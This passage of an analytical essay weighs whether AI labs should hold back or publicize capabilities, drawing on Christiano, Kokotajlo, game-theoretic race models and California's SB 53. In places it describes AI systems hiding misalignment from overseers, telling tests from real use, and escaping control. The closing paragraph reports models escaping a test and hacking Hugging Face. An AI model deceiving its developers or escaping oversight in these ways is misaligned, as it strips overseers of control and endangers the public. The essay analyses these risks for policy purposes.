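Anthropic most likely held back for a while, told people so in private, and then changed course without announcing it. Most of the evidence is people's memories of private conversations, so it cannot establish whether Amodei made a promise or described a plan. Either way, Anthropic had not tied its hands in the CSET paper's sense, because it had made no public commitment that outsiders could hold it to. The policy would also have been stricter than many experts in the GovAI survey wanted.

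### Publicity without release

By 2026, labs were publicizing the capabilities of models the public could not yet use, including some they did not plan to release. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, it published a 244-page system card for the model with no intention of releasing it to the public. Anthropic considered a broad release irresponsible because the model was so capable at cybersecurity. It gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing so that defenders could prepare before less careful developers had similar models.

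Anthropic was trying to prevent misuse, not to slow a race, and in its effect on a race, its approach was nearly the opposite of the one it took in 2022. OpenAI had to rely on rumours about Claude in 2022, whereas in 2026 every competitor could read about Mythos on the day of the announcement, and Google and Microsoft were Glasswing partners. Cottier's study of GPT-3 suggests that learning what is possible can be enough to prompt a rich rival to start work.

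Critics questioned Anthropic's motives. In *The Compute Confession* (2026), an investor newsletter published on the day of the announcement, Ben Pouladian argued that Anthropic restricted the model mainly because it lacked the hardware to run it widely. He saw the safety explanation as a flattering way to present that shortage. Both explanations could be true, since a company short of computing power can also have a dangerous model. A commentary titled *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that OpenAI similarly announced in 2019 that its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, then released it in stages over the year. Jack Clark, who made the public case for that decision, later cofounded Anthropic.

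Labs also announced results from internal models when they had no such restriction to explain. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found on lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026). Cryptographers need to know about new attacks, so the lattice papers are easier to justify as disclosure than the geometry result. But through both announcements, the labs also told investors and rivals that they had powerful models in reserve.

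Warnings can have the same effect. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* (2026) reported that, in the paper making this call, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into its codebase. That figure supports the warning that AI may soon build its own successors, but it is also good advertising for Claude. Three days before the call, Anthropic had announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* reported that critics called such warnings from both companies "fear-mongering" or a calculated attempt to win over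 investors. The timing makes the suspicion understandable, but Anthropic could have issued much the same warning sincerely.

Labs also no longer decided entirely on their own whether to limit a release. In June 2026, Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported that OpenAI would first offer GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, amid confusion over the US government's wish to review new models before public release. Such a delay may slow a race, but it is poor evidence that a lab has adopted the restraint norm.

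In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise never to train a model without adequate safety guarantees in advance, according to the website Frontier Voices. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given how fast AI was advancing. The pause that Anthropic proposed four months later would also bind its rivals, unlike its 2022 decision to hold back Claude.

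## The objection that restraint keeps the public and governments in the dark

A lab that keeps a capability quiet hides it from officials, voters and outside researchers as well as from rivals. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (July 2023), Paul Christiano argued that keeping these groups uninformed is worse than the faster AI progress that secrecy prevents. At the time, he ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, tested whether AI models were becoming capable enough to cause a catastrophe. He encouraged the team to publish more of its tests and results, and more about what AI agents (systems that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks) could and could not do. He accepted that this might draw more investment into AI.

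### Whether information is worth the acceleration

Christiano first argued that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. For example, how well a lab guards a model against theft depends on how much harm it thinks a thief could do with the model. Even a careful lab can go wrong if it mistakenly believes its model cannot tell a test from real use. He guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by "tens of percent".

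He also thought that information about capabilities would affect policy more than investment. The people most eager to build AI were already short of chips and trained researchers, so more enthusiasm would speed them up less and less. They also knew the models from daily work, whereas officials depended on what others published. He made an exception for dramatic incidents, such as an AI system taking over a data centre, which might prompt governments to act even without published tests.

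The history of GPT-3 partly contradicts Christiano. Google and DeepMind had plenty of experts in 2020, yet Cottier found that they had underrated large language models. His claim is more convincing for 2023, when ChatGPT had already alarmed Google.

His third point was that spending more now slows progress later. If labs buy all the available chips this year, they can train bigger models next year, but the next increase has to wait for manufacturers to make more chips, and the one after that for new factories. He thought this applied especially to agents, which he believed had received little investment compared with the models inside them. Making the easy improvements to agents early would leave fewer for later, when AI would be more dangerous and time more valuable.

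Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back about half a day later, though he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. He also guessed that a day of technical safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful, because researchers could study the dangerous systems directly. On those figures the trade breaks even, since half a day at double value makes up for the day lost. Across his range, the result runs from losing a full day to gaining the equivalent of 0.8 of a day of safety work now. Christiano was unsure whether faster progress on agents was good overall, and he advised against pursuing it for the sake of safety.

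His overall "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. He did not derive this figure, and it is best read as an indication of how far he thought the benefits outweighed the harm.

Several steps in the argument depend on conditions in 2023. The half-day offset assumes that agents are a neglected area. Christiano noted that the offset must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding up everything by a day makes everything happen a day sooner. He added that it is naturally negative in areas with heavy investment. Labs now invest heavily in agents, so his estimate probably no longer holds.

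Christiano also considered agents an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, because they worked through steps that people could read. A commenter replied that labs would probably train agents end to end, rewarding them for results, which would make their workings harder to follow. Labs have since relied heavily on such training. But Christiano said the case for sharing information could hold without the claim that agents are unusually safe.

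Finally, he expected information to matter most over the following few years, when the main danger was that AI would take people by surprise. People no longer need a report from ARC Evals to learn that AI is powerful. But outsiders can still underestimate models that labs use only internally, so the argument about precautions is now stronger than the one about payback.

Ajeya Cotra, a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy, wanted to fund better measurements of what systems built from language models could do in the real world. She expected this to bring superhuman AI sooner, but thought it would also help convince people that such AI was close, if it was, and let labs and governments tie precautions to capabilities. Before going ahead, she asked 47 fairly senior people who worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2023 whether the funding would do more good than harm. She was worried about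 the "unilateralist's curse": when many people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic person may take it even though most of the others think it harmful.

Of the 30 people who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Support was less enthusiastic than it appears, since 11 of the 30 described their first instinct as torn. But even if all 17 who did not reply had been opposed, supporters would still have been a narrow majority of those invited.

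Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was among the four with no idea. He thought evaluations had a good chance of missing the real problems and giving people a false sense of security. He also saw no workable plan for what to do once a test found a dangerous capability. This is a serious objection to Christiano's argument, because information reduces risk only if someone acts on it.

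A critic of the survey argued that an independent party should have run it. Cotra had considerable influence over funding in the field, chose the participants herself, did not make the survey anonymous and opened her email by saying that she wanted to launch the programme. People who hoped for a grant had a reason to agree with her. Cotra also disclosed that she was married to Christiano, so ARC Evals could not apply for the money. The survey is decent evidence that few specialists strongly opposed measuring capabilities, but Cotra did not ask whether labs should publicize their capabilities.

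### Secrecy about the most powerful models

Christiano was writing about models that people could already use. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was more worried about models that the public does not know exist. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, he guessed that labs typically announced a new frontier capability three to nine months after it existed. He predicted that a lab with AGI would keep it secret for longer while using it to automate research and build more powerful systems. The lab would do this partly because it feared that publicity would make competitors race harder, which is also the main reason for the restraint norm.

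Kokotajlo's first objection to such secrecy is that it raises the risk of losing control of the AI. Perhaps a few dozen people would check whether the AI had the goals its makers intended. Some failures are easy to notice and fix, but others lead the AI to hide the problem. Once a system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to the company's computers, a single hidden failure could be catastrophic. He thought a small group in a hurry would probably miss at least one hidden failure, and that outside researchers could apply 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to finding them.

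His second objection applies even if the AI works as intended. The company's leaders and a few officials would have extraordinary power, and they could use the AI to take over the government. They might start with a smaller abuse, such as asking it how to avoid prosecution for reckless decisions they had already made. Kokotajlo once thought the best protection was for good people to build AGI first, but came to believe that even good people would be tempted.

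He used to think that announcing AGI milestones would make rivals speed up, but by 2025 he expected them to race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to find out whatever the American public knew. He noted that the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

The evidence for this view is mixed. OpenAI reportedly learned of Claude through rumours in 2022, so secrecy did not stop a rival from worrying. But eight months after Kokotajlo's essay, OpenAI responded to Gemini 3 by postponing other projects to improve ChatGPT, so it had evidently not been working on ChatGPT as hard as it could. Gemini 3 was a released product, though, and an announcement alone might have had less effect.

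Kokotajlo wanted labs to promise not to develop AGI in secret, and companies and governments to make the promise enforceable. Once a model reached a set score, for example, its developer would publish the best results of all its internal models. The developer would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to those models and publish a "safety case", a document arguing that the models do not endanger the public. Employees could criticize the safety case openly. He did not want labs to release the models' weights, the numbers that someone would need to run a copy. He said he was not confident in these proposals.

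A commenter replied that disclosure would help rival American companies a great deal. Published scores would point to promising research directions and help competitors raise very large investments, and rivals with access to the models could train their own on the outputs. The disagreement depends on the size of this boost, but nobody in the exchange estimated it. Another commenter answered that investors and people in the industry already mostly know what is happening, while everyone else can dismiss rumours as hype until a credible source confirms them. If that is right, official disclosure adds more to public knowledge than to competition.

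The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues implies that secrecy becomes more valuable near the end of the race, which is when Kokotajlo thinks it is most dangerous.

### Learning that a rival has stopped

Armstrong and colleagues' warning about accurate knowledge of rivals comes from a model in which teams make a single choice about safety and cannot react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can react. Each firm advances its technology at a constant speed until it decides to stop for good. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm keeps advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

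A firm whose rival has stopped will keep going only while the growth in its profits outweighs this risk. Once the risk is high enough, both firms would rather stop together than go on. If each firm immediately sees what the other does, neither will go past that point. Either can safely stop there, because the other will see it and stop too.

Suppose a firm learns late that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first then falls behind while its rival carries on, and the danger continues. If the average delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, so both may keep racing forever even though this makes disaster certain. In a simple version of the model, the critical delay is (λ − α + β)/(*r*α), where λ is the risk of disaster per unit of time, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *r*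 is the rate at which firms discount future profits. With λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and *r* = 0.1, the critical delay is 15 units of time, while a continuing race would end in disaster after one unit on average. In this example, delay alone is a weak obstacle to stopping if both firms are known to be rational.

Distrust is a bigger obstacle. Fudenberg and Koh next supposed that each firm might be a "crazy" type that never stops. The table uses the same figures, but now each firm believes there is only about an 8% chance that the other is rational, which counts as intermediate trust in this example.

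| Average delay in learning of a stop | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 | Both stop at once, or both race forever |
| About 0.6 to 2.3 | Both race forever |
| Less than about 0.6 | One may stop first and the other follow, though they may still race forever |

Faster detection can therefore make things worse before it makes them better. Two firms might agree to stop on the same day, but each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other really stopped. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting, so the agreement collapses. Detection has to be faster still before it is worthwhile for one firm to stop first and count on a rational rival to follow. With these figures, faster detection does harm only if firms put the chance that their rival is rational between about 7% and 12%, so the result is more a warning than a general argument against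 transparency.

The firms in this model observe a decision to stop, not a capability. A launch video or a table of test scores would not show whether a lab had stopped developing more powerful systems. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude would not count as stopping, since the company delayed a release but continued its research. The model supports ways of verifying a pause, but it is of little help in deciding whether labs should publicize what their systems can do.

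In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) address hidden capabilities directly. In their model, two firms can each develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety. "Pacing" means that both firms advance at speed *g*, level with safety.

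In one version, a firm sees its rival's capabilities only when the rival deploys them, after a delay *L*. A firm that secretly switches to full speed can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the other notices. Kokotajlo guessed that the delay for AI labs is three to nine months. If so, and if *g* is one half, the secret lead is 1.5 to 4.5 months of development at full speed.

How much this matters depends on the danger. Suppose the risk of disaster is a constant λ whenever technology is ahead of safety, with α and β as before. If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), at least one firm will always want to break away, however short the delay. If λ is at least (1 − *g*)α, the firms can sustain pacing whatever the delay. Between these levels, pacing works only if the delay is short enough, so revealing internal progress before deployment could help both firms. Fudenberg and Koh suggested doing this through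 an independent evaluator inside each company, such as METR, the successor to ARC Evals.

This is the best theoretical support for disclosing capabilities to rivals, but joint racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay, so openness makes cooperation possible without ensuring it. In the model, a technology also creates no risk until the firm deploys it, which leaves out Kokotajlo's fear that a secret AI system could escape control inside the lab.

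### Disclosure without promotion

Plain disclosure could give both sides much of what they want. Karnofsky objected mainly to spectacle, which he doubted would teach people the right lesson. Christiano wanted test results, which a lab can publish without spectacle.

The remaining conflict is over who should receive the information. Rivals and investors can read any public report, even a plainly written one, and leaving out the methods only partly solves this. Reporting in confidence to a regulator avoids most of the problem, but then outside scientists cannot check the lab's conclusions. It also resembles the arrangement Kokotajlo feared, in which only company leaders and a few officials know what is happening. Letting vetted outside researchers test internal models is a reasonable compromise, though results become harder to keep from rivals as more researchers take part.

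Existing laws divide information between the public and regulators in a similar way. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its fullest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models offered in the EU, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The table lists the main disclosures that large labs must make. The Californian ones come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

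| Law | What labs must disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | How they assess and manage catastrophic risks | The public |
| SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments for each new model, by the time of release | The public |
| SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services |
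| EU AI Act | A summary of the data used for training | The public |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, including evaluation results | The EU's AI Office and national regulators, on request |
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model meets or will meet the systemic-risk threshold | The European Commission |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving systemic-risk models | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators |

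Neither law requires promotion, and SB 53 allows labs to remove trade secrets from what they publish. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. This ban may restrain some exaggeration, but a lab can still promote an accurate and exciting result as much as it likes.

SB 53 does little to inform the public about unreleased models. A lab does not have to publish a report on a model that it uses only internally. The summaries it sends to the state are exempt from public-records requests, and officials may share them only with people who have a specific need to know. This secrecy keeps the disclosures from helping rival labs, but it allows far less public scrutiny than Kokotajlo wanted.

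Even officials can miss important events. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mostly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, but also includes models that deceive their developers in especially dangerous ways. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack, and that the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called the omission a mistake. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it. The request fits Christiano's exception for dramatic incidents, since it followed a hack rather than a published evaluation.
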